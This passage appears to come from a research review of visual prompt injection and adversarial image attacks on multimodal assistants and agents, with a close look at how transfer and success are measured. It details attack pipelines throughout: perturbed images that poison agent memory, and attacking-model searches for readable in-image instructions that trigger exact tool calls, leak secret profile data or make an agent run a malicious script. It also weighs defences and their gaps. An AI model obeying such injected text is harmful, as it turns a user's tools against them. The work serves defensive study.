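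In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) attacked five such memory systems with perturbed images. The user shares a genuine picture, but the attacker alters it before it reaches the assistant, for instance through a compromised image host or a malicious library in an app. The attacker cannot change any text or see the memory. The perturbation is limited to 16/255, and the attacker uses three CLIP encoders to make the altered image match both a false picture and its caption.

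The researchers tested two situations. In what they call poisoning, the conversation already describes the event in the picture. The user may have discussed a healthy lunch, for example, but the altered photo makes the assistant save a high-calorie one to memory. In injection, the picture introduces a new topic and the user asks what it shows. The assistant describes the false content and saves that description to memory, with no earlier text to contradict it.

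The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the model that answers the questions.

| Memory system | Poisoning, reported success | Poisoning, altered entry retrieved | Injection, reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | 81.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| UniversalRAG | 79.3% | 89.2% | 56.3% |
| Mem0 | 61.8% | 69.5% | 37.5% |
| AUGUSTUS | 48.3% | 54.4% | 43.8% |
| NGMemory | 37.2% | 41.9% | 81.3% |

Bouzidi and colleagues report average success rates of 61.6% for poisoning and 58.4% for injection. They define poisoning success as the share of questions for which the answer resembles the attacker's chosen picture, but in all five systems this figure is almost exactly 89% of the rate at which the system retrieved the altered entry. When they stored the real target picture instead of a perturbed one, the two rates were identical in every system. The poisoning score therefore seems to depend on retrieval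 and a fixed factor for the images, and hardly at all on what GPT-4o answered.

The loss of correct answers measures the harm better, and it was only about 17% in each system. The text of the conversation often contained the answer, so GPT-4o could respond correctly even after retrieving a false picture.

An injection attempt counted as successful if the answer contained the false claim. With UniversalRAG as the memory system, the rates were 48.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 56.3% for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 81.3% for GPT-4.1. All but the first are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers tested those models on 16 questions. GPT-4.1 would then have repeated the false claim 13 times and GPT-4o nine times. These results are enough to show that the attack works on several companies' models, but not to rank the models.

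In this test on GPT-4o, the perturbed image worked about as well as replacing the user's photo with the real target picture. The two produced the false claim equally often in three of the five memory systems, and their rates differed by no more than one question in the other two. The attack's failures came mostly from how the systems retrieved and used a false memory, and less from imperfect transfer.

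In Mem0, a vision-language model describes the picture, a language model extracts separate facts from the description, and the system stores those facts as text. As with the web agent's captions, a false perception becomes a written statement, and later steps have little to show that it is wrong. Injection succeeded less often on Mem0 than on any other system, but poisoning succeeded more often on Mem0 than on two of the others, so converting pictures to text does not clearly protect against these attacks.

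Bouzidi and colleagues also had a language model screen the descriptions before storage. The screening had no effect on the attack, because a fluent description of the wrong picture looks like any other. Processing the images worked better. On GPT-4o-mini, blurring reduced the attack's average success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 18.8%. Neither test used images that the attacker had prepared to withstand the processing.

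The study scored only answers, so it doesn't show that a false memory leads to a harmful tool call. Such a call is plausible when a request relies on memory. For example, an assistant whose memory wrongly lists a meal as free of an allergen might order it again. The attacker doesn't need to know when the user will make that request, but can't cause the user to make it.

### Which actions a false picture can reach

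This route can affect any action that, under the user's request, depends on what a picture shows. An agent may buy the wrong product, approve a refund because a photo seems to show damage, or remove a harmless post. It may also fail to act, for instance because it wrongly concludes that nothing on the page meets the user's criteria. In each case the agent uses a tool for the purpose the user intended and takes the arguments from the page or the request.

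An attacker who only makes the model misread a picture can trigger only tool calls that some reading of the picture would justify. When the clerk asked only for the total on an invoice, a false total could change the answer, but it gave the assistant no reason to create a calendar entry named "Lunch". Similarly, a misread product photo cannot supply an unfamiliar email address as the recipient of the user's files.

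An attacker might try to get around this by making the model see a picture of the desired action. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) used a version of this idea in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*. For an instruction to polish some writing, they generated a picture of a person doing that and perturbed another image to resemble it. But a picture of someone editing a text doesn't contain a request to edit anything. They write that perturbing the image alone "may not guarantee precise control" over the agent's output, and they also add malicious text to the user's command and to outside documents.

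The line between misleading a model and controlling its actions is less clear when the picture contains text. If the user asks the agent to email the address on a business card, an image that made the model read a different address would let the attacker choose the recipient. CLIP surrogates are poorly suited to this because they capture general meaning better than exact spelling. Printing legible text in the image would be more direct, and the text could also contain an instruction.

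Restricting which tools an agent may use does little to prevent wrong actions caused this way, because the user has authorised the tool and asked for that kind of action. Asking the user to confirm the purchase would help more if the confirmation included the seller's photo, because a person still sees a black kettle in it.

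## Images written and revised by an attacking model

An attacker can trigger an action unrelated to the user's request by writing an instruction in the image that the model then obeys. Chen and colleagues did this to closed commercial models with a line of readable text, which a language model revised until it worked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each issued the attacker's exact tool call in 47% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 85%.

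### Why a printed instruction usually loses

Current models read text in images well, but when it conflicts with what the user has typed, they usually follow the typed text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. When the models received only one instruction, they nearly always followed it, whether it was typed or in an image. When they received both, they followed the typed one more often, from twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi K2.6.

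Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches models to follow mainly typed instructions, and Chen and colleagues suggest the same explanation. To test it, Zhang's team compared four open models before and after instruction training. On Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate rose from 2% to 69% for typed injections, but only from 0% to 5% for injections in images. The team also fine-tuned three open models on harmless instructions shown as images, which raised the success rate of injections in images by 13 to 19 percentage points. The fine-tuning test is more convincing because it changed only what the models had learned about images. It also suggests that a company could accidentally weaken this protection when it trains a model to work from screenshots.

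### A search guided by the target's replies

In Chen and colleagues' attack, the text in the image contains the output the attacker wants and a request to produce it. The model can do this and still answer the user, so the two requests compete less directly than if the attack tried to persuade the model to abandon the user's task. If the attacker wants private information they don't know, the text contains only the opening of a reply, which the model tends to complete.

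To find effective text, an attacking model proposes 32 versions in each round, and software prints each one as a single line at the top of a copy of the image. The target model receives each copy with the user's question. A judge model scores the responses from 1 to 10, and the attacking model revises the highest-scoring version in the next round. The search ends when a response scores high enough or after 50 rounds, so each case can take up to 1,600 queries.

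The attacking model uses the scores to see how close it has come to success. A call to the right tool with wrong arguments is still a failure, but it is much closer to success than a call to the wrong tool or no call at all. The judge only guides the search, and a fixed rule determines whether the attack has succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the attacking model and the judge. Among the models the researchers tried that didn't refuse the task, it was the best attacking model.

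The researchers also kept a library of text patterns from earlier successful attacks. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, look for common features in the records of past attacks, and used the results as starting points for later attacks.

The attack requires access to the target model but no gradients. In the main test, the attacking model also received the user's question, so it could adapt the text to the exact context in which the target would see it.

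### One hundred documents, each with an unrelated tool call

The test used 100 images from DocVQA, a public collection of questions about scanned documents. Chen and colleagues paired each question with its own unrelated tool call, such as transferring money or deleting a code repository. The system prompt described the tool and told the model to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it, so a model that followed these instructions would never have made the call. The researchers counted only exact matches with the target call as successes.

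The table shows the success rate as the researchers added each part of the method. The last column gives the median number of rounds in successful searches.

| Target model | Plain-language request | Desired output shown | With the library | With the full search | Median rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% | 1 |
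| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% | 3 |

The same method was even better at extracting private data than at triggering tool calls, which leave less room for error. The researchers put an invented person's profile in the system prompt, with an instruction to keep it secret, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the particular item the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, 99% against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% to 100% against the open models.

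A rate of 47% means that the search found a working image in 47 of the 100 cases, not that each image works 47% of the time. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,600 attempts, the chance of at least one success reaches 47% even if p, the chance of success per attempt, is only 0.04%. An attacker needs the image to work again after posting it, so a success that depended on so much luck would be of little use. But luck cannot explain most of the results, because text optimised on GPT-5.5 still worked 30% of the time when the researchers printed it on a different document and asked a different question.

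Attacks that used gradients from other models almost always failed. The CLIP attack by Wu and colleagues scored 0% on all six models, even with no limit on how much it could change the image. To rule out low image resolution as the cause, Chen and colleagues built a second attack that optimised high-resolution images on three small open vision-language models. It also scored 0% throughout, including on larger models from two of the same families. A third attack reached at most 10%, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also class it among attacks that write instructions in the image, so the written instructions may explain some of its few successes.

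The comparison favours the new method because the gradient-based attacks never queried the target. In a fairer test, the researchers took text that the attacking model had optimised on one commercial model and tried it on another. The success rates were lower, but still well above zero.

### What each part of the method adds

Without any search, showing the desired output raised the average success rate across the six models from 8.7% to 31.7%. Most of this gain came from the open models. On GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 9% to 6%, a difference of only three cases. Chen and colleagues publish two tool-call examples, one for Gemini 3.1 Pro and one for GPT-5.5, and in both the final text is an ordinary request for the action. So the search can end with a different kind of text than it started with, and getting the model to repeat a given output doesn't explain every success.

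The library added 43 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 on Qwen3-VL-32B, but at most two on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Some of the gain may come simply from having 32 different sentences to choose from. The version used for this comparison was finished after the main attacks, so it may also contain patterns learned from the same 100 cases. An attacker with new documents might do somewhat worse.

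Almost all of the successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came from the search. A test that stopped before the search would have measured a 6% success rate on both models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would have measured 75%, close to the final 85%. A short list of fixed injections can therefore identify a very vulnerable model, but a low success rate is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

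The search took longest on Claude Opus 4.7, where the median success came after 17 rounds, or about 540 images. This median excludes failed searches, each of which used all 50 rounds. With failures included, an attacker would have needed about 2,450 queries per success on Claude Opus 4.7 and about 590 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Needing that many queries would deter casual attackers more than well-funded ones, especially if the same text can be reused many times.

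### Text prepared on another model

Chen and colleagues tested transfer by optimising text on Claude Opus 4.7 and trying it on the other two commercial models. The text succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the paper is inconsistent about which cases these percentages cover.

Optimising the text on Claude helped much more on GPT-5.5 than on Gemini. On GPT-5.5, unoptimised text that just showed the desired output worked in only 6% of cases, and the optimised text worked about three times as often. On Gemini, the unoptimised text already worked in 32% of cases, and optimising it added only a little. Much of the apparent transfer to Gemini may reflect its general tendency to follow text in images.

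The researchers also tested whether the text transferred to other documents and questions on the same model. Text optimised for one case and printed on another randomly chosen image worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about two-thirds of the original rates. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly what the user will ask.

Someone who posts an image on a public page may know neither the model nor the question, and the researchers did not test changing both together. If the two changes reduced success independently, the success rate would be about 13% on GPT-5.5 and 26% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are rough guesses, because text flexible enough to work after one change may also be more likely to work after the other.

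One advantage of readable text over a perturbation is that different models recover the same words from an image even if their internal representations are very different. A perturbation depends on those representations.

Second, when the image contains text, the model writes the tool call itself. Each company's models use their own format for tool calls and divide text into tokens differently, so a perturbation optimised for one model's exact output would have to produce a different string of tokens on another. Text can name the function and its arguments, and each model then puts them into its own format, as it does for a user's request. The attacker still has to know the tool's name or describe the action clearly enough for the model to choose the right tool.

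Readable text doesn't always transfer. Hofer and colleagues' injections almost always failed on GPT-5, even though they contained a plain request. They surrounded that request with nonsensical tokens fitted to a small Qwen model, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacking model wrote ordinary language and had to overcome one of the most resistant targets. Either difference could explain why its text transferred better. Chen and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.7 as a surrogate, so it isn't known whether text prepared on a more easily attacked model would have worked as well.

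### How visible the text has to be

On the two more resistant models, the attack needed text that a person could easily see. Chen and colleagues varied the text's position, size and contrast one at a time.

| How the text appeared | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard line at the top | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| In the centre of the image | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| At the smallest size tested | 7% | 5% | 76% |
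| At the lowest contrast tested | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Gemini still followed text that was small or almost the same colour as its background, so a user might not notice the attack. Someone who looked at the scans given to Claude or GPT-5.5 would probably see a strange line above the document.

An earlier attack searched for a good layout automatically. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTypo*, adjusted the text's position, size, colour and transparency to minimise

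−(average similarity between the attacker's text and the models' captions) + λ · (visible difference from the original image)

Several vision-language models captioned each version of the image. The first term falls as their captions come closer to the attacker's text, and the second penalises changes that people would notice. The weight λ balances the two. The researchers found that making the text less conspicuous made the attack less successful.

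AgentTypo also has an attacking model that revises the wording, a model that scores the agent's response, and a growing library of strategies. Li and colleagues tested it on 77 web tasks from the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, with at most 20 rounds of revision. When the attacker could change only the image, the average success rate ranged from 31% on Claude 3 Opus to 45% on GPT-4o. The CLIP perturbation reached 14% and 23% on the same two models. Text had the largest advantage when the attacker needed exact wording. AgentTypo made agents give a wrong email address in 65% of attempts, compared with none for the perturbation.

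These results aren't directly comparable with those for exact tool calls. AgentTypo's goals included producing false information as well as wrong actions, and a language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, although an attack had to work in all three trials. The agents also captioned every picture on the page, so the model choosing the next action could receive the attacker's words as typed text. The newer experiment had no captioning step.

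In a test outside the benchmark, Chen and colleagues sent an image and a text message to OpenClaw, an agent connected to the chat service Discord. These inputs made the agent overwrite one of its configuration files, then download and run a malicious script.

### Defences against text in images

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences on the images that had succeeded against the unprotected models. Three of the defences use GPT-5-mini to extract the text from the image, then give the target model that text along with the original image.

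| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
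| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, enclosed in warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Extracting all the text and enclosing it in warnings gave the most consistent protection, reducing the average rate across the three models from 60% to 11%. Removing suspected injections from the extracted text did much less by itself, because the target model could still read the injection in the original image and had no warning to distrust it. Adding a warning reduced the rate from 19% to 3% on Claude and from 46% to 16% on Gemini.

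Warnings did little to protect GPT-5.5. An instruction to call tools only when the user asked for them reduced its hijack rate by only one percentage point. Lowering the image resolution worked far better, bringing the rate to 4%, which is consistent with GPT-5.5's low rate on small text. A developer who chose a defence because it worked on another company's model could therefore have almost no protection.

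Even the best of these results probably overstate the protection, because the researchers did not let the attacking model adapt to the defences. Zhang and colleagues show how much adaptation can matter. When they showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite images of short texts that another automated method had optimised as typed injections, the texts triggered the attacker's chosen tool 14% of the time. When the method optimised new texts for display as images, the rate rose to 56%. On three other models the rate stayed at 2% or below, so adapting doesn't always help the attacker.

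Chen and colleagues also do not report how the defences affected answers to users' questions. Lowering the resolution could easily make small print on an invoice unreadable.

Another option is to screen images before the agent receives them. Li and colleagues used a small captioning model to find and block images that contained instructions. This reduced the success rate on GPT-4o from 68% to 21% for the version of AgentTypo that also changed the page's text. Screening took much longer on pages with many images. It also depends on the screening model being able to read the same text as the target model. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports a security company's claim that skewed text escaped text-extraction tools while models could still read it, but gives no success rates.

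Developers can also train a model to ignore such text. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the same model. The first stays fixed and receives the image with a blank patch over the injection. The second receives the full image and writes a reply. At each token of that reply, training moves the second copy's next-token probabilities towards those of the first. The second copy thus learns to answer as if the injection were absent. The injection's location is needed only during training.

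On the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this training reduced the share of image injections that the model followed, even partly, from 9.4% to zero. Before training, the injections also made the model's answers to users' questions less accurate when it didn't follow them. Its accuracy was 59.3% with clean images and 46.6% with attacked ones, and training raised its accuracy with attacked images to 59.7%. Two prompt-based defences increased the share of injections the model followed, to 12.0% and 13.4%.

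The zero is weak evidence of the method's strength, because the untrained model already ignored more than nine in ten of the injections. The injections asked for a random string of characters rather than a tool call. Two rival training methods also reduced the rate to zero, so the test was too easy to show which of the three was strongest. Hong and colleagues did not adapt the injections to the defences. Their method preserved correct answers better than most of the alternatives, but nobody has shown that it would withstand 1,600 attempts by a strong attacking model.

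### Images that arrive through a tool

In the document experiment, the image was part of the user's message, as when the clerk uploads a scan. An agent may instead receive the image from a tool, for example when it opens an email attachment or takes a screenshot. Chen and colleagues did not test this case, but they expect the attack to work less well because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority than user messages.

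The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied a defence that converts untrusted text into images so that models are less likely to obey it. The defence does not protect against content that is already an image, but to test it they had to put attackers' text in images inside tool outputs. They used simulated banking tasks and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal with the right details.

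Two automated methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours, produced a large pool of attacks. The researchers tried every attack on each model and counted a task as compromised if any of them worked. When the text was shown as images, the rates were 12% for Claude Opus 4.7, 17% for GPT-5.5, 40% for Kimi K2.6 and 98% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the same attacks were typed as text, the rates were 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. The unrounded percentages fit a set of 42 tasks, so each of these two models had only one fewer compromised task with images than with typed text.

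The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are well below the 47% that both reached when the image was in the user's message. Chen and colleagues would expect this difference, but the two experiments used different tasks and attacks. The attackers in the banking tasks also controlled only the words, because the software displayed every tool output in the same plain style. Someone who sends an attachment can also choose the size and position of the text, which both made a large difference on these two models. A direct test would put the same optimised images in a user's message and in a tool's output, with everything else unchanged.

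## How transfer is measured

O-Attack's image perturbations made ten frontier models produce captions resembling a target picture in 77% of tests on average. Text optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 issue the exact tool call the attacker chose in only 20% of cases. These rates don't show that perturbations transfer better than text, because they measure different outcomes. When Chen and colleagues tested whether perturbations could trigger exact tool calls, the perturbations almost always failed.

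### Four criteria of success

| Criterion | What counts as a success | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Similar caption | The model describes the altered picture much as it describes the target picture | A language model scores the similarity from 0 to 1 |
| Keywords | The description contains enough of the words people chose for the target picture | A language model looks for the words or close synonyms |
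| Changed action | The agent takes a step that serves the attacker | A program or a language model checks the steps |
| Exact tool call | The function and every argument match | A fixed rule |

Li and colleagues evaluated M-Attack by both caption-based criteria. For the first, the target model captioned the altered picture and the target picture, and a judge scored the similarity of the two captions. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success, although under the judge's instructions, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 are for captions that share a general theme but differ in their descriptions. For the second, people labelled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o searched the captions for those keywords. The results below all come from the same attack on 100 pictures.

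| Target model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

Results under one criterion cannot be converted to the other by a fixed factor, because the similarity score was more lenient than the easiest keyword test on GPT-4o but slightly stricter on Claude.

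The threshold can also change how two attacks compare. On a larger set of 1,000 pictures, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o about twice as often as an older attack, AnyAttack, at a threshold of 0.3 (87% against 42%), and more than seven times as often at 0.4 (61% against 8%). On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AnyAttack was ahead at 0.3 and M-Attack at 0.4, though both differences are small enough to be chance.

When an attack targets an agent's actions, its measured success rate depends on whether attempts count or only completed attacks. *VPI-Bench* (2025) reports the two separately. On Amazon pages, Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted the attacker's task 48% of the time and completed it 32% of the time. If only completed attacks count, an agent that tries to obey the attacker but clicks the wrong button looks safe, though a more capable successor might complete the attack.

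*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an agent as perceiving a hidden instruction only if the agent writes the instruction out. An agent that recovers part of the text may still click the attacker's button, so an attack can succeed even when the agent fails the perception test.

Requiring an exact tool call leaves the least room for interpretation, but many papers use looser rules for text outputs. *AVERT* (2026), a paper on a defence, applies a different rule to each attack it tests. One attack succeeds if the answer begins with the target string, another if the answer reproduces at least 80% of the target's words in order, and a third only if the tool call has the attacker's exact arguments. Under the 80% rule, an answer could omit the web address from a ten-word target and still count as a success.

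Papers differ in their success criteria as well as their models and tasks, so their rates can't be ranked together. Chen and colleagues wrote plain-language instructions in the style of *VPI-Bench* and got no exact tool calls from Claude Opus 4.7. The newer model may resist better than Sonnet 3.7, an exact call may be harder to obtain than a few clicks, or the tasks may differ in difficulty. Scoring the same responses under both criteria would isolate the effect of the criterion.

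### Where a judging model errs

Suppose a judge recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures. If the true success rate is p, the judge will report on average

s·p + f·(1 − p)

If the judge detects 95% of successful attacks (s = 0.95) and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes (f = 0.05), a true transfer rate of 50% is measured as 50%, because the missed successes and false positives cancel out. A true rate of zero is measured as 5%. Judge error therefore matters most when an attack hardly transfers, because false positives can be mistaken for transfer.

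In the experiment by Liu and Lao, only 50 of 6,615 replies contained any trace of the attacker's phrase. A judge that wrongly saw a trace in 0.5% of replies would have reported about 33 even with no injections. They checked their judge against Claude Opus 4.7 on 110 pairs of replies and got a kappa of 0.77 for injections, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. They call Claude a human labeller, but it and the judge are both language models and may share mistakes. Liu and Lao also warn that running the judge again reproduces individual verdicts only to within about 5%, so they published the original verdicts.

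A numerical score can look more precise than it is. In Li and colleagues' test on 1,000 pictures, raising the success threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, or from 0.6 to 0.7, did not change the success rate of either attack on any of the three models, apparently because the judge almost never gave scores in those ranges. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, however, cut M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o from 61% to 40%.

GPT-4o was both a target of M-Attack and the model that matched the keywords. It may match keywords to its own descriptions more readily than to another model's. Li and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the matches by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

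The perturbation can also affect a judge that looks at the altered picture. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, found that perturbed images made several kinds of judge give inflated scores for quality or safety. In a transfer test, such a judge might see the same false content as the target model and accept the model's description as accurate. The researcher would then record a successful attack as a failure. Giving the judge only text, or the original picture, avoids this.

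Fixed rules have the opposite weakness, because they can count a successful attack as a failure. If a model pays the attacker's account but words the payment reference differently, the payment fails an exact-match test even though the money is still stolen. For one of Fu and colleagues' images, most replies contained an email call that would have run, but none matched exactly.

### A percentage of what?

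Chen and colleagues report that text optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their table also lists retention rates of 43% and 46%. These equal each success rate divided by the rate achieved when the search ran directly on that model (20/47 for GPT-5.5 and 39/85 for Gemini). In the paper's text, however, they describe retention as the share of injections successful on Claude that also succeeded on the other model.

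For GPT-5.5, the two descriptions happen to give the same denominator, because the search succeeded in 47 of 100 cases on Claude and 47 of 100 on GPT-5.5.

The figures differ for Gemini. The 46% can't be a share of Claude's 47 successes, because 21 cases would be 45% and 22 would be 47%. The figures outside the brackets, 20% and 39%, are most likely shares of all 100 cases. They can't be shares of 47 either, since nine cases would be 19% and ten would be 21%, while 18 would be 38% and 19 would be 40%.

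| Possible meaning | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 100 cases | 20% | 39% |
| Relative to the direct attack on the same model | 20/47 = 43% | 39/85 = 46% |
| Share of Claude's successes, if all transferred successes came from them | 20/47 = 43% | 39/47 = 83% |

The last row assumes that text from Claude's 53 failed searches never worked on Gemini, or that the researchers never tried it. If they did try it, some of Gemini's 39 successes may have come from those searches. For example, if 25 came from Claude's successes and 14 from its failures, the text would have transferred in 53% of the first group and 26% of the second. A record of each case that listed the text tried and whether it worked on each model would show whether this happened.

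The difference between 46% and 83% matters for judging the risk. An attacker who posts only images that worked on the surrogate wants to know what share of them will work on other models. Retention instead compares transfer with a direct attack on the target, so it depends on how hard the researchers tried to make the direct attack work. Before the search, text from the attack library worked on GPT-5.5 in only 6% of cases. If the researchers had stopped there, the same 20 transferred successes would have given a retention rate of 333%.

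### How much a hundred cases can show

Even with a clear criterion and denominator, a test on 100 documents only estimates the rate on similar documents. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For a measured rate p in n independent cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 47 successes in 100, the interval is about 37% to 57%, so one of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could be noticeably more vulnerable even though both scored 47%. The gap between 20% and 39% for the transferred text is more reliable, because the intervals, 13% to 29% and 30% to 49%, don't overlap.

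If an attack fails in all 100 test cases, the upper limit on its success rate is still about 4%. That is low for a single image, but it could be enough for an attacker who can post hundreds of different images. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,800 failures in a row. The zeros for gradient-based attacks in Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore show that exact tool calls rarely transfer this way, but not how rarely. Testing the same 100 cases on six models provides less evidence than testing 600 different cases, because a document that defeats the attack on one model may defeat it on all of them.

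Rates for a subset are even less certain. If 20 of Claude's 47 successful injections worked on GPT-5.5, the interval for the transfer rate is 30% to 57%. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tested injected text in scientific papers, warns that some of its models have extreme rates because only a few of their cases qualified for the subset.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error, so a biased sample can produce a larger error. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o with 95 of its first 100 pictures, which gives a confidence interval of 89% to 98%. Its success rate on all 1,000 pictures was 86.8%, below that interval, possibly because the first 100 were easier than average.

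### Conditions that move the rate

Two studies can use the same criterion and still count repeated attempts differently. An image that works 30% of the time will work at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, but in all three only 3% of the time. AgentTypo required success in all three trials, while Chen and colleagues' search ends at the first success. Showing each finished image to the model several more times would reveal how many of those successes were due to chance.

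The number of queries matters just as much. Chen and colleagues used 1,600 per case and suggest that researchers with less money use fewer. A test with fewer queries is still useful for comparing models, but the number has to be reported with the result. The equivalent for perturbations is the number of optimisation steps. Adding 200 steps to M-Attack raised its success rate on Gemini and Claude by about ten percentage points.

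Larger perturbations transfer better. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded 26% of the time with a perturbation limit of 4/255, 82% with 8/255 and 95% with 16/255. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rates were 1%, 5% and 29%, so a test at 8/255 would have made Claude look almost immune. Attacks with the same limit can also differ in how visible their changes are. At 16/255, M-Attack changed each brightness value by about 8 levels on average and AnyAttack by about 12.

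Resizing an image can destroy an attack or create one. Halving the resolution and then restoring it removed most of the successes on GPT-5.5. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* describes an image whose hidden message the model missed at full size but recovered after the image was shrunk. Li and colleagues resized their pictures to 224 by 224 pixels before the attack. A deployed assistant may receive a much larger screenshot and shrink it, so researchers need to report the size of the file they tested and any processing they know of.

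The user's request also affects the result. In a caption test, the user only asks what the picture shows, the request that best suits a perception attack. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier study of written injections for testing only images sent without a competing task, and say much other work used a generic request or let the attacker choose the request.

Their own experiment with a simulated OpenClaw agent gave the attacker more control, allowing a text message as well as an image. Text alone, even after a long search, overwrote a configuration file in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5. A fixed message with an optimised image did so in 100% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% on GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 rate was almost twice that in the document test, even though the success rule was stricter because the model also had to output nothing besides the call. All 100 cases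 used the same file-writing tool. The 90% also isn't a rate for images alone, because the attacker's text came with the image.

Unlike with open weights, a company can change a commercial model, its image processing or a filter in front of it without changing the public name. If an old image then fails, the researcher can't tell whether the perturbation was fragile or the product changed. *AVERT* names the dated version of the model that graded how useful answers were, and uses that version for every method it compares. Researchers can do the same for target models when the company offers dated versions. Otherwise, they can record the date of each test and run a fixed set of images at the start and end of testing. Small differences between the two runs prove little, because a hosted model can give different answers even when nothing has changed.

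### What the older literature got wrong

Many of these problems first appeared in research on image classifiers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed that research in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* and tested 23 attacks against 11 defences. They considered only about half of the earlier comparisons fair.

They first complain that papers often skipped the most similar earlier method or gave it weaker settings. Several attacks average the gradient over randomly altered copies of the picture at each step, much as M-Attack uses random crops. One of them, VT, succeeded 68.6% of the time in one test using 20 copies. DI, an older method, reached 76.5% with 20 copies, but VT had looked like an improvement because DI was run with a single copy, which gave 65.4%. When the researchers gave every method in DI's group the same number of copies, DI, the earliest, beat all the others.

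Stopping every attack after the same number of steps can also give misleading results. Some attacks peaked within ten steps and then got worse, while others were still improving when they were stopped. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which shows whether a method ran for too few or too many.

They also object that most papers cap the change to any pixel and treat all attacks within that limit as equally hidden. By five other measures, almost all the transfer attacks were easier to notice than ordinary projected gradient descent with the same limit. Some attacks may therefore transfer better partly because they alter the image more.

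How well a defence worked depended on the attack, so testing it against one attack could mislead a developer about another. Against projected gradient descent, the purification method DiffPure let through 13% of the images and another purifier, NRP, let through 79%. Against CDA, an attack that generates perturbations with a trained network, DiffPure let through 62% and NRP 4%.

These experiments counted any wrong label as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a specific tool call. Even among classifiers, one attack that caused wrong labels on three other networks 66% to 92% of the time produced the attacker's chosen label only 9% of the time on average. The percentages are therefore of little use for predicting transfer between assistants, but the same mistakes in comparing attacks also occur in research on assistants. For example, part of O-Attack's advantage over M-Attack came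 from comparing more crops per step.

### Controls for a transfer test

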